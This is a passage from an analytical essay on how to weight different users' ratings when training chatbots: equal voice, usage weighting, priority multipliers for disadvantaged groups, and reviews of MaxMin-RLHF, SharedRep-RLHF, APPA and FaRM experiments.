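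Harsanyi's utilitarianism also gives each person the same weight, which it applies to their utility, a measure of how well their preferences are satisfied. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the society with the highest average utility. This doesn't require giving everyone an equal voice. If a choice of style affects one person's utility a hundred times as much as another's, the effect on the first person changes the average a hundred times as much. Harsanyi's principle therefore leads to the same conclusion as the argument from total benefit, and has the same difficulty in measuring what each person gains.

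The stronger argument for equal voice comes from political equality. According to *Equality of power and fair public decision making*, political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* connects anonymity with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion of voting equality among citizens. On this view, people are entitled to an equal say in shared decisions because they are equals, even if unequal votes would sometimes produce better results. A citizen who follows politics every day has the same single vote as one who thinks about it once every four years.

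A private chatbot with a few thousand users and plenty of rivals probably doesn't involve shared decisions of this kind. The case is stronger for a single model that answers questions about history, health and politics for hundreds of millions of people, because its defaults can influence what a whole public reads. People who dislike the result are more likely to accept it if they had the same say as everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues likewise expect including more people's views to bring broader acceptance.

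A company could reply that dissatisfied users can leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that consumers' choices in a well-functioning market can be a legitimate way to exert pressure, but they think leaving is a good substitute for a say only in large anonymous groups, and only when the decision does not have to reflect people's interests in complex ways. Chatbot users are numerous and anonymous, but when one leaves, the company learns very little about which of the chatbot's many behaviours was the reason. Some users also cannot leave, because their school or employer chose the product.

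Experience in farmers' cooperatives suggests another advantage of counting each person equally. Reynolds, in *The One Member-One Vote Rule in Cooperatives*, argues that equal votes encourage boards to look for solutions most members can accept, while votes in proportion to use give large customers a reason to form coalitions for control. Chatbot raters do not elect a board, so the comparison is limited. But businesses or campaign groups could organise heavy rating if they knew that each additional rating brought more influence.

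### Objections to counting everyone once

Counting each person equally ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 find it intolerable, that answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with the Borda score, which in the ideal case determines how standard training ranks responses. The score can favour bland answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

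Weighting by use doesn't account for how much people care about each rating, because it measures only how often they rate. A developer could ask for ratings on a scale, but people might exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person answers honestly, the average is 5. If they give a 0 instead, it falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. Using the median would remove this incentive, since it is 6 either way, but the strength of the third person's dislike would then have no effect on the result.

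A second complaint is that equal voice gives a casual visitor as much influence as someone who relies on the chatbot every day, such as a blind person who uses it to read letters. This objection is serious when the people who use the chatbot most also rely on it most. But people can rely heavily on something they rarely use, such as an emergency telephone line. A minimum level of use before ratings count, like the thresholds for voting that Kenkel discusses, would exclude people who tried the chatbot once out of curiosity, but also people who have little access to it.

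Some ways of giving people an equal voice take more account of what they use the chatbot for than others. Dividing all of a person's ratings by $N_i$ resembles a proposal by the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca, which Angell and Huseby discuss. Under their proposal, everyone would receive the same total voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them. Suppose one person gives two ratings, both on medical advice, and another gives 64 ratings, two of them on medical advice. Equal totals give the first person 32 times as much weight on medical questions, although both may care about them equally.

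Angell and Huseby reject the proposal, arguing that a person's influence on one decision should not depend on how many others affect them. A developer could follow their advice by normalising within each topic, so that everyone who uses a topic has equal weight on it. Both people would then have an equal voice on medical advice, and the second would also have a voice on whatever else they asked about. The total weight per person would no longer be equal, so this version departs from equal voice as defined here.

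Finally, equal voice can leave a minority permanently outvoted, as happens to the disadvantaged users in the example. Some developers make this worse before training by reducing several annotators' judgements of the same pair to a majority vote, which removes the judgements of even a 40 percent minority from the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many deployed methods do this.

Weighting by use protects a minority only if its members rate a lot. A better remedy is to avoid forcing one answer on everybody. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting methods that select several responses, which the chatbot could present together. They add that if disagreement lasts, people with different values could have different AI systems, just as friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can eat in different places. But Conitzer and colleagues warn that this might divide people unnecessarily, and that systems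 with different goals could come into conflict.

### Rules in between

A developer can combine counting every rating with counting every person once. The Washington State Legislature's *Allocation of voting power of patron members* (2019) already permits a similar mixture in cooperatives, where votes can be allocated by member, by use or by a combination of the two. Reynolds and colleagues report that cooperatives with proportional voting give each member at least one vote, and that some limit how many votes a member can have.

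One family of rules sets a person's weight to

$$w_i=N_i^{\,a}.$$

Setting $a=1$ gives usage weighting, and $a=0$ gives equal voice. With $a=1/2$, a person's weight is proportional to the square root of their number of ratings, so someone who gives four times as many ratings has twice the weight. The table compares three intermediate rules in the example of 100 users.

| Rule | Heavy user's weight relative to a disadvantaged user's | X | Y | Z | X's share against Z |
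|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage weighting | 32 | 64% | 30% | 6% | 0.79 |
| Half usage weighting, half equal voice | 6.2 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Square root of ratings | 5.7 | 31% | 52% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Weight by information, $\rho=0.1$ | 4.8 | 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.55 |
| Equal voice | 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |

All three compromises put Y first, as equal voice does, but they still prefer X to Z, as usage weighting does. The choice of exponent matters more than the decision to compromise. X overtakes Z once $a$ exceeds about 0.32 and Y once it exceeds about 0.70. A developer who chose the exponent after seeing the results could therefore choose whether X or Y comes first.

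Square-root weights have a history in voting theory, but they solve a different problem there. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the democratic weights of nations*, ask how many votes each delegate should have when delegates represent groups of different sizes. They find that weights proportional to the square root of group size give every individual equal influence if people's preferences are independent and follow the same distribution. If preferences differ systematically between groups, the right weights quickly move towards being proportional to group size.

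A heavy user's 64 ratings all reflect one person's tastes, so treating them as a constituency of 64 independent people would violate the theorem's main assumption. The best argument for a square root in chatbot training is that each additional answer may benefit a user less than the one before. If someone who receives four times as many answers benefits twice as much in total, the argument from total benefit recommends a weight of $\sqrt{u_i}$. But nobody appears to have measured how the benefit of a chatbot grows with use, so the square root is a guess for now.

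The fourth rule in the table has a clearer basis. If $\rho$ is again the share of variation due to lasting differences between people, a person's ratings contain information in proportion to

$$w_i=\frac{N_i}{1+(N_i-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho=0$, every rating is independent and the weights are the same as usage weighting. When $\rho=1$, a person's later ratings add no information to the first, and the weights are the same as equal voice. With $\rho=0.1$, a heavy user's 64 ratings count as about 8.8 independent ones, and no number of ratings could count as more than 10. These weights give the most precise estimate of the population's average preference if tastes are unrelated to how often people rate. In the example, tastes and rating frequency are closely related, so the estimate would be precise but biased towards X.

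Compromise rules also have the weaknesses of both approaches, so a developer that adopts one has to guard against duplicate accounts and mass rating. Someone who divides a fixed number of ratings among $k$ accounts multiplies their weight by $k^{1-a}$. Under a square-root rule, using four accounts instead of one doubles their weight, as does giving four times as many ratings from one account.

### When the kind of question matters

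The arguments for usage weighting are strongest in cases like code formatting. Badly formatted code wastes a little time on every request, so a person's stake grows with use. It mostly affects people who ask for code, and someone who never does loses nothing if programmers decide how it looks. Programmers who use the chatbot all day also have more chances to notice which format causes trouble.

Contested moral questions differ in each of these respects. A person who asks about abortion ten times a month does not have ten times the stake in how a chatbot describes it, and long experience with the product does not make them an authority on the subject. The answer also affects other people. Stanford's slides use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own life and "nosy" preferences about what other people do. A user who rates an answer about abortion may be saying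 what they would like to read, but training uses that rating to help determine what everyone else will read. The argument from political equality therefore applies directly to these questions, and the number of ratings a person gives seems irrelevant.

For questions of fact, it makes sense to weight ratings by their accuracy and independence. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard training treats disagreement as noise around a judgement that everyone shares. That assumption is reasonable when people are checking whether a calculation is correct. But it is often better to test an answer directly than to rely on votes, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

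Many choices don't fit into just one of these groups. A warm tone is partly a matter of personal taste, which suggests a setting that each user can change. But warmth can become flattery, and heavy users who depend on a chatbot for company may reward the behaviour that keeps them dependent. For such choices, the case for weighting ratings by hours of use is weak, even though the ratings concern the user's own conversations.

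A developer could sort prompts by topic and use a different rule for each, weighting people nearly in proportion to use for code formatting and equally for moral questions. Someone would still have to decide where each topic begins and ends. A question about medical treatment may combine facts, personal taste and morality, and whoever classifies it also determines whose ratings count most. Even with separate weights, a single reward model can apply what it learned from code to other topics.

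## How to give disadvantaged groups more weight, and what models then learn

Under equal voice, the 60 ordinary users in the example outvote the 30 disadvantaged ones. A developer who wants to change this can multiply each disadvantaged person's weight, or give every group the same total weight whatever its size. Two other methods put extra weight on whichever group the chatbot currently serves worst, whether or not that group is disadvantaged. In published experiments, the worst-served group was the majority in one case, and in another men scored lowest among the groups shown.

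### Multipliers and oversampling

A fixed multiplier is the $c$ used so far. If a group makes up a share $q$ of the users and the developer wants it to hold a share $s$ of the total weight, the multiplier has to be

$$c=\frac{s(1-q)}{q(1-s)}.$$

Giving the disadvantaged 30 percent half of the weight therefore takes a $c$ of about 2.3.

This formula multiplies people's weights, and multiplying the weights of ratings has a very different effect. If a developer pools all 1,000 ratings and triples the weight of those from disadvantaged users, their 60 ratings count as 180 out of 1,120, or 16 percent, which is about half their share of the population. The multiplier would have to be 6.7 to match equal voice, and about 20 to match $c=3$. A company could truthfully say that it triples the weight of disadvantaged users' ratings even if those users still had much less influence than everyone else.

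Oversampling draws some people more often, which on average has the same effect as multiplying their loss. With $c=3$, each draw in the lottery version of training would be three times as likely to land on a given disadvantaged user as on a given user outside the group. In 1,000 draws, each of the disadvantaged users' 60 ratings would come up about nine times, compared with five under equal voice. This repetition adds to the risk that the model learns those particular ratings instead of general tastes.

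Giving a few ratings more weight also gives their errors more weight. Under equal voice, one disadvantaged user's rating moves the overall result by 0.5 percentage points. With $c=3$ it moves the result by 0.9 points, so five careless ratings could shift the result by almost 5 points. This is why the effective number of ratings fell from 368 to 174 in the earlier table.

Pollsters use "oversampling" to mean interviewing extra members of a small group, which is more useful. If each disadvantaged user gave five ratings instead of two, the developer would have 90 more ratings and, with $c=3$, an effective number of 387. That is slightly more than under equal voice without the extra ratings. A developer who plans to use a large multiplier should therefore collect more ratings from the group first.

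### Deriving the multiplier from a priority for the worse off

So far $c=3$ has been an arbitrary choice. One way to justify a number is to decide how much more a small benefit matters when it goes to someone who is worse off. Let $u$ be a person's level of benefit, and give each small gain the weight

$$u^{-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the priority. If disadvantaged users are at level $u_d$ and everyone else is at $u_o$, the multiplier is

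$$c=\left(\frac{u_o}{u_d}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

A person at half the benefit level of the others gets a weight of $2^\gamma$. With $\gamma=0$, a one-unit gain counts the same whoever receives it. With $\gamma=1$, a 1 percent gain counts the same for everyone, so each unit counts twice as much for someone who has half as much.

| $\gamma$ | Multiplier $c$ | X | Y | Z | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
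| 0 | 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 368 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 9% | 53% | 38% | 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 8% | 46% | 46% | 234 |
| 2 | 4 | 5% | 32% | 63% | 143 |
| 3 | 8 | 3% | 19% | 77% | 99 |

The disadvantaged users' style, Z, ties with Y at $\gamma=1$ and wins at higher values. In the earlier variant where Y is a compromise, Z needs a multiplier of 3.3, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 1.7.

The answer also depends on how badly off the disadvantaged users are. If they were at three quarters of the others' level instead of half, Z would overtake Y only once $\gamma$ exceeded 2.4. A developer has to make a moral choice of $\gamma$ and a factual estimate of the ratio $u_o/u_d$, and could get either wrong. The calculation also assumes that everyone gains equally from getting their favourite style. If they don't, each person's weight has to be multiplied by how much they would gain.

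Who gets extra weight depends on what $u$ measures. If $u$ measures how well a person's life is going, a chatbot will barely change it, so the multiplier can stay fixed. If $u$ measures how much the person benefits from the chatbot, the multiplier has to fall as the chatbot gets better for them. The first measure would give extra weight to a poor programmer whom the chatbot serves well, while the second would instead give it to a rich person whose dialect the chatbot handles badly. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, all the weight moves to whoever has the lowest $u$.

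### Equal weight for each group

A developer can avoid choosing a multiplier by giving every group the same total weight. Each person's weight is then one divided by the size of their group. In the example, groups X, Y and Z would each get a third of the total weight.

This raises the disadvantaged users' share from 30 to 33 percent, but the heavy users gain the most, going from 10 to 33 percent, because they are the smallest group. Each heavy user would have three times the weight of a disadvantaged user. Equal group weights favour small groups, whether or not they are disadvantaged.

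The result also depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups, even when nobody's opinion changes. If there are only two groups, the disadvantaged and everybody else, Z gets 50 percent, Y 43 and X 7. If the developer keeps the original three groups but splits the disadvantaged users by age, Z gets 50 percent and X and Y get 25 each.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested equal group weights with real people in *Whose Preferences?*, a study of content moderation. They recruited annotators on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites for paid online tasks, and asked them how moderators should treat two comments that mention different social groups. Answers differed significantly by the annotators' race, age, political stance, education and LGBTQ+ identity.

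The researchers then compared a single classifier that gave each annotation equal weight with an ensemble of classifiers, trained on different demographic groups, that gave each group equal weight. The ensemble performed better for people at the intersections of these groups. This is encouraging, but the ensemble differed in both its weighting and its use of separate classifiers, which may have helped by capturing each group's views more accurately. The finding also covers only people at the intersections, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the largest groups lost.

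Chakraborty and colleagues provide clearer evidence on the effect of group size, though from simulated raters. They had GPT-4 play two groups with different tastes and varied only the number of users in each. With equal numbers, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73 and 49 percent. When it was ten times as large, they were 72 and 42 percent, so the model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than random guessing would.

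This test was missing from Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment. When the groups went from a ten-to-one ratio back to equal numbers, accuracy fell by 5 points for the larger group and rose by 28 points for the smaller one. Reweighting would probably do less well, because the even split gave the reward model more ratings from the smaller group to learn from, while reweighting would only multiply the few ratings that group gave.

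### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed another solution, MaxMin-RLHF, which introduced the worst-off-group objective to chatbot training. Instead of maximising an average over users, training maximises the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot, $r_u$ is the reward from group $u$'s own reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

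To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. After that, it trains the chatbot. At each training step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward, picks the group with the lowest, and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. The group chosen may change from one step to the next.

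In the 100-person example, suppose users get a benefit of 1 from their favourite style and 0 from the others. Without the drift penalty, the best solution is to use each style in a third of the answers, whatever the group sizes, since any other mix would leave some group with less. The ordinary users would then see their favourite in a third of answers, compared with all of them if the chatbot always used Y. But if Y is worth 0.6 to everyone who ranks it second, always using Y gives each group at least 0.6. The objective can therefore greatly reduce a majority's benefit or not reduce it at all, depending on whether a good compromise exists.

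The first experiment allowed such a compromise. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 percent liked positive reviews and the other 20 percent liked short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, the reviews were positive and short. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so the majority had little to lose.

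The next experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups played by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts suited each group's tastes better than the original Tulu2's answers. The table averages the results over the three pairs.

| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
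| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The second group gained almost 12 points compared with the 10-to-1 model, and the first group lost nothing. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had an advantage, because the researchers describe training its reward models on two groups of equal size. The fairest comparison is therefore with the first row, against which the second group gained only about 4 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is around 7 points, so the 4-point gain could easily be chance.

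Neither experiment involved a socially disadvantaged group. All of these groups were constructed, and differences such as preferring short film reviews to cheerful ones don't reflect how well off people are.

Another difficulty is that people's choices alone cannot show which group has the lowest reward, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but could change which group looks worst off. The published version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) acknowledges that choices reveal a group's rewards only up to such a constant, and it makes groups comparable by assuming that rewards have a particular mathematical form.

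### When the worst-off group is also small

A separate reward model for each group has to learn from that group's ratings alone. The longer version of the paper, by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), explains why this makes MaxMin-RLHF work poorly for small groups. If a group supplies $N_u$ ratings, the bound on the error of its reward model shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_u}}.$$

This factor is ten times as large for a group that supplies 1 percent of the ratings as it would be if the group supplied all of them. Training then gives heavy weight to satisfying the group without reliable information about what its members want.

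SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's ratings to learn a small set of features that matter to people in general, such as brevity or correctness. It then needs each group's own ratings only to learn how much that group cares about each feature. The film-review experiment used only two shared features, whereas the reward model internally represents a text as 768 numbers.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on two main tasks. In the first, GPT-2 again continued film reviews. This time the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority put 70 percent of the weight on positive sentiment and 30 percent on brevity. In the second, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved school maths problems. The majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning, but both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score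 out of 1.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

If the developer knew the groups' true rewards, training for the worst-off group would give the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. MaxMin-RLHF fell well short of both, especially when the minority was small. The researchers estimate from their repeat of the original GPT-2 experiment that a minority needs about 20 percent of the data before it comes close to parity.

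On reviews with a 1 percent minority, both groups did better with the less noisy method, SharedRep-RLHF. The majority scored 0.693, compared with 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF, so it did not necessarily benefit from the minority's poor results. By another measure, the majority did slightly worse under SharedRep-RLHF. Answers for the majority beat those of a model trained on the true rewards 21 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent under MaxMin-RLHF.

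The conflict between the groups was clearer on maths. As the minority's share grew from 5 to 15 percent, its score under MaxMin-RLHF rose from 0.137 to 0.317, while the majority's fell from 0.687 to 0.538. At these larger shares, MaxMin-RLHF also served the minority better than SharedRep-RLHF did. Shared features help most when a group has too few ratings for a model to learn its tastes from those alone, and can hinder learning once it has enough. Both tasks also include, by design, a taste that the groups share. This suits SharedRep-RLHF, which would not help a group whose wishes had nothing in common with anyone else's.

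In a third experiment, on conversations with an assistant, the worst-off group was the majority. Most raters cared about harmlessness and helpfulness, and a minority of 1 or 10 percent cared only about helpfulness. Under MaxMin-RLHF with a 1 percent minority, the minority's average score was −0.038 and the majority's was −0.119. On these scores, a developer who aimed to help the worst-off group would give priority to the majority.

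SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score to 0.017, which the researchers count as a success, but the majority's score fell to −0.329. Both methods aim to help the worst-off group, and by that measure SharedRep-RLHF did worse in this case. The researchers constructed the groups in all three experiments from automatic scores.

Even finding the worst-off group can take a lot of data. In the researchers' analysis, the number of ratings sufficient to identify it grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures the gap between that group and the next. Halving the gap multiplies this number by 16. Fewer ratings might be enough in practice, but two groups that are almost equally badly served will be hard to rank.

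### Weights that rise while a group is served badly

Training for one group at a time discards what the other groups' ratings could contribute at that step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep every group in play and adjust the weights as training proceeds. Each group $g$ has a running score $h_g$, which combines 80 percent of its previous value with 20 percent of the group's latest average reward. The group's weight at the next step is

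$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight, and one that is 0.2 lower gets 7.4 times as much. If the ordinary, heavy and disadvantaged users had running scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their weights would be 9, 24 and 67 percent, whatever the sizes of the groups. If the disadvantaged users' score then rose to 0.85, their weight would drop to 31 percent. Once all groups are served about equally well, the method returns to equal weight per group.

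The experiments used two sets of opinion surveys, one comparing countries and the other comparing demographic groups in the US. Real people answered the surveys, but most groups had not answered every question, so a separate model predicted each group's answers and the researchers trained the chatbot on those predictions. The chatbot had to give either a probability for each answer option or a ranking of the options. Its reward from each group depended on how closely its response matched the group's predicted opinions.

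Srewa and colleagues tested three models with 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters. The results below are for the largest, Llama-3.2-3B, with the average over groups first and the worst-served group second.

| Test | Equal weight per group | Worst group only | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, rankings | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
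| US groups, probabilities | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, rankings | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

Adaptive weights gave the best average in all four rows and the best result for the worst-served group in three. Training only for the worst-served group often gave worse results, even for that group, perhaps because the model keeps switching between groups without learning enough about any of them.

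The paper's headline improvement of up to 28 percent for the worst-served group comes from one test, in which Gemma-2-2B ranked options for different countries and the score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. When the same model gave probabilities instead, the gain was about 4 percent. Adaptive weights also did not always do best. For example, when the smallest model gave probabilities for US groups, adaptive weights averaged 0.780, while training for the worst group averaged 0.823.

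The method ignores group size, so these gains did not come from making a single majority worse off. Some groups still scored lower than they would have with equal weights, even where the average rose. On the US rankings, Gemma's average over groups also fell, from 0.518 to 0.503.

A group can be badly served without being disadvantaged, as the US results show. Srewa and colleagues plotted scores for eight US groups, including men, white people, people earning at least $100,000 and people who had not finished high school. For Gemma with adaptive weights, men had the lowest score, so the formula would give them more weight than any of the other seven groups, including people who had not finished high school.

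### Whom existing reward models serve badly

An audit of reward models gives some idea of who might gain from such methods. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models with the choices of PRISM's more than 1,500 participants. For each group, they calculated how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant did, then took the difference between the best- and worst-served groups.

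| Participants grouped by | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |

Some of these gaps are probably inflated. When there are many small groups, as for religion, the best and worst will differ noticeably by chance. The significance tests also treat the comparisons as independent, although each participant supplied several, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. Still, gaps by location were statistically significant for eight of the nine models, so some of the differences are probably real.

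Li and colleagues also asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers written as non-binary people scored −6.02 on average, compared with −5.57 for men and −5.47 for women. Answers written as non-religious people scored higher than those written as members of any religion. Because language models wrote the answers, a low score could reflect a poor imitation of the group's views as well as a bias against the group.

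The proposed remedy, FaRM, retrains a finished reward model to give similar scores to answers written for different groups, without changing anyone's weight. A penalty discourages changing the model too much. In two reward models, the average gap between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points and from 5.5 to 3.1. Retraining also made the reward model less capable. In the second model, accuracy on a standard test fell from 91.6 to 81.8 percent for ordinary chat and from 92.7 to 87.5 percent for safety. Agreement rose for groups that the model had served badly and sometimes fell slightly for groups it had served well, which were often majorities.

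Narrowing the gap between groups is a risky target on its own. Li and colleagues point out that a reward model trained only to equalise the scores could give every answer the same score. It would treat all groups identically but be useless to all of them. Developers should therefore check that the worst-served group's results have improved, not just that the gap has narrowed.

None of these five studies gave people more weight because they belonged to a socially disadvantaged group. The closest evidence with real raters is Lerner and colleagues' ensemble, which gave groups equal weight whether or not they were disadvantaged. A direct test would need real raters whose income or education is known. Researchers could normalise each person's ratings, train chatbots with $c$ set to 1, 2 and 3, and ask other members of each group to rate the results. This would measure what disadvantaged people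 gain and what everyone else loses.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

To use a multiplier, a developer has to know who is disadvantaged. Li and colleagues note that privacy, cost or a lack of data can make this hard to find out. A developer could guess from people's language, location or writing, but mistakes weaken the compensation. Suppose that with $c=3$ the developer correctly identifies 80 percent of the disadvantaged users in the example and wrongly labels 10 percent of everyone else as disadvantaged. Z still leads Y by 48 percent to 44. If the developer identifies only 60 percent, Y leads Z by 48 percent to 44. The people the developer misses may well be those who write least and have the most to gain.

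Asking users directly avoids some of these errors, but users who falsely claim to be disadvantaged get more weight. With $c=3$, Y would overtake Z if 16 of the 60 ordinary users did this.

Srewa and colleagues reduce the privacy problem by keeping each group's data separate and sending the developer only the group's rewards, but someone still has to sort people into groups first. The robust method of Hashimoto and colleagues can work without demographic labels. MaxMin-RLHF can too, because it sorts raters by what they choose. In the simulation, it assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds, but those users came from two groups with sharply different tastes.

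This method groups users by taste. If poor users want much the same style as rich users, the algorithm will put them together and give the poor users no extra weight. If poor users disagree among themselves, it will split them across several groups. A developer who wants to help people because they are disadvantaged therefore has to find out or guess who they are.

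## Should disadvantaged groups count for more?

At least four arguments support giving disadvantaged people extra weight: they are worse off, they have been excluded, they notice harms that others miss, and they need protection from prejudice. Each argument justifies a different weight, on different questions and for a different length of time, so none of them exactly justifies applying a multiplier such as $c=3$ to every rating a person gives.

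### Priority for the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known statement of the first argument in his lecture *Equality or Priority?*. His Priority View holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, also tend to help badly off people first, because such people are usually easier to help. Parfit's view gives them priority even when they are harder to help and would gain less.

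Adler (2016), in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, compares two outcomes for three people, whose levels of well-being are 10, 30 and 40 in the first and 11, 25 and 40 in the second. The second is one unit better for the worst-off person and five units worse for the next, so the total falls from 80 to 76. Someone who accepts the Priority View could still prefer it, but only if a unit counts for more than five times as much when it goes to the first person as when it goes to the second. With the $u^{-\gamma}$ weights from the previous section, that requires a $\gamma$ above about 1.7. Parfit didn't propose a number. He thought large enough benefits to better-off people could outweigh smaller ones to worse-off people, and that we have to judge how large.

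The Priority View is about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. Suppose a company narrows the gap between groups by making its chatbot worse for the best-served users and no better for anyone else. People who value equality for its own sake would have to call this an improvement in one respect, which many find absurd. On the Priority View, nothing has improved. Philosophers still disagree about this view. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defends the principle behind it but argues that the view itself fails.

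Extra weight given to a group because its members are worse off would shrink as their position improved, and would end when they were no longer worse off than other users.

Governments already use weights that look similar. Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up what a policy is worth to each person in money, regardless of whether the people who gain are rich or poor. Current British guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), lets analysts multiply a group's gains and losses by

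$$\left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3},$$

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, so £1,000 for its members counts as roughly £2,460.

However, these weights don't give anyone priority in Parfit's sense. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value to people as their incomes rise. Acland and Greenberg's *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* calls such weights "utility-weights" and distinguishes them from weights that promote equity. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) similarly presents income weights as a way to remove a bias against people with low incomes.

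A chatbot company would need this kind of correction if it chose between versions by comparing revenue. The British formula would give someone with a tenth of another person's income about 20 times the weight per pound. Equal voice makes the correction unnecessary because it counts people instead of money. To justify a $c$ above 1, a developer has to argue that the same gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and the British guidance doesn't include that argument.

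### From welfare to preferences

The Priority View gives extra weight to a person's benefits, while a training weight gives it to their opinions. Let $g_i$ be the change in person $i$'s well-being if the chatbot does A instead of B, and let $a_i$ be the priority for that person. A developer who accepts the Priority View should choose A if

$$\sum_i a_i\,g_i>0.$$

At best, a rating shows whether $g_i$, the effect of the choice on person $i$, is positive or negative. To produce the same decision as summing $a_i g_i$, each rating would need a weight of $a_i|g_i|$, the person's priority multiplied by how much the choice affects them. Giving someone's rating extra weight therefore makes sense only if the choice affects their well-being and their rating is a good guide to what benefits them.

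How an assistant handles a dialect can meet both conditions. In an invented example, 30 of an assistant's 100 users are disadvantaged and write in a dialect that it often misreads. The developer could train it to ask a short question whenever a phrase means one thing in the dialect and another in the standard language. Each dialect speaker would gain 5 units of well-being, while each of the other 70 users would lose 3 because they would get unnecessary questions.

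Under equal voice, the change fails by 70 votes to 30. It would also lower total well-being, since the gains add up to 150 and the losses to 210. But if benefits to the dialect speakers matter twice as much, their gains count as 300 and the change is worth making. Each dialect speaker's rating should then get $2\times5/3$, or about 3.3, times the weight of anyone else's. If the others lost only 1 unit each, the change would raise total well-being, and a weight of 5 would be justified without any priority for the worse off. That weight would reflect what each person has at stake, so a rich speaker of the dialect should get it too.

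The link is much weaker when users disagree about whether the chatbot should describe eating meat as wrong. Suppose 20 of the 30 disadvantaged users and 25 of the 70 others want it to. Under equal voice, their share is 45 percent. If the developer sets $c=3$ on every question, their share rises to 53 percent and the chatbot changes its position. Being poor doesn't give someone special insight into the moral status of animals, though it may give them a stake in the price of food. The chatbot's wording also has little effect on any user's well-being. If $g_i$ is close to zero for everyone, the Priority View gives no reason for the change, however large $a_i$ is.

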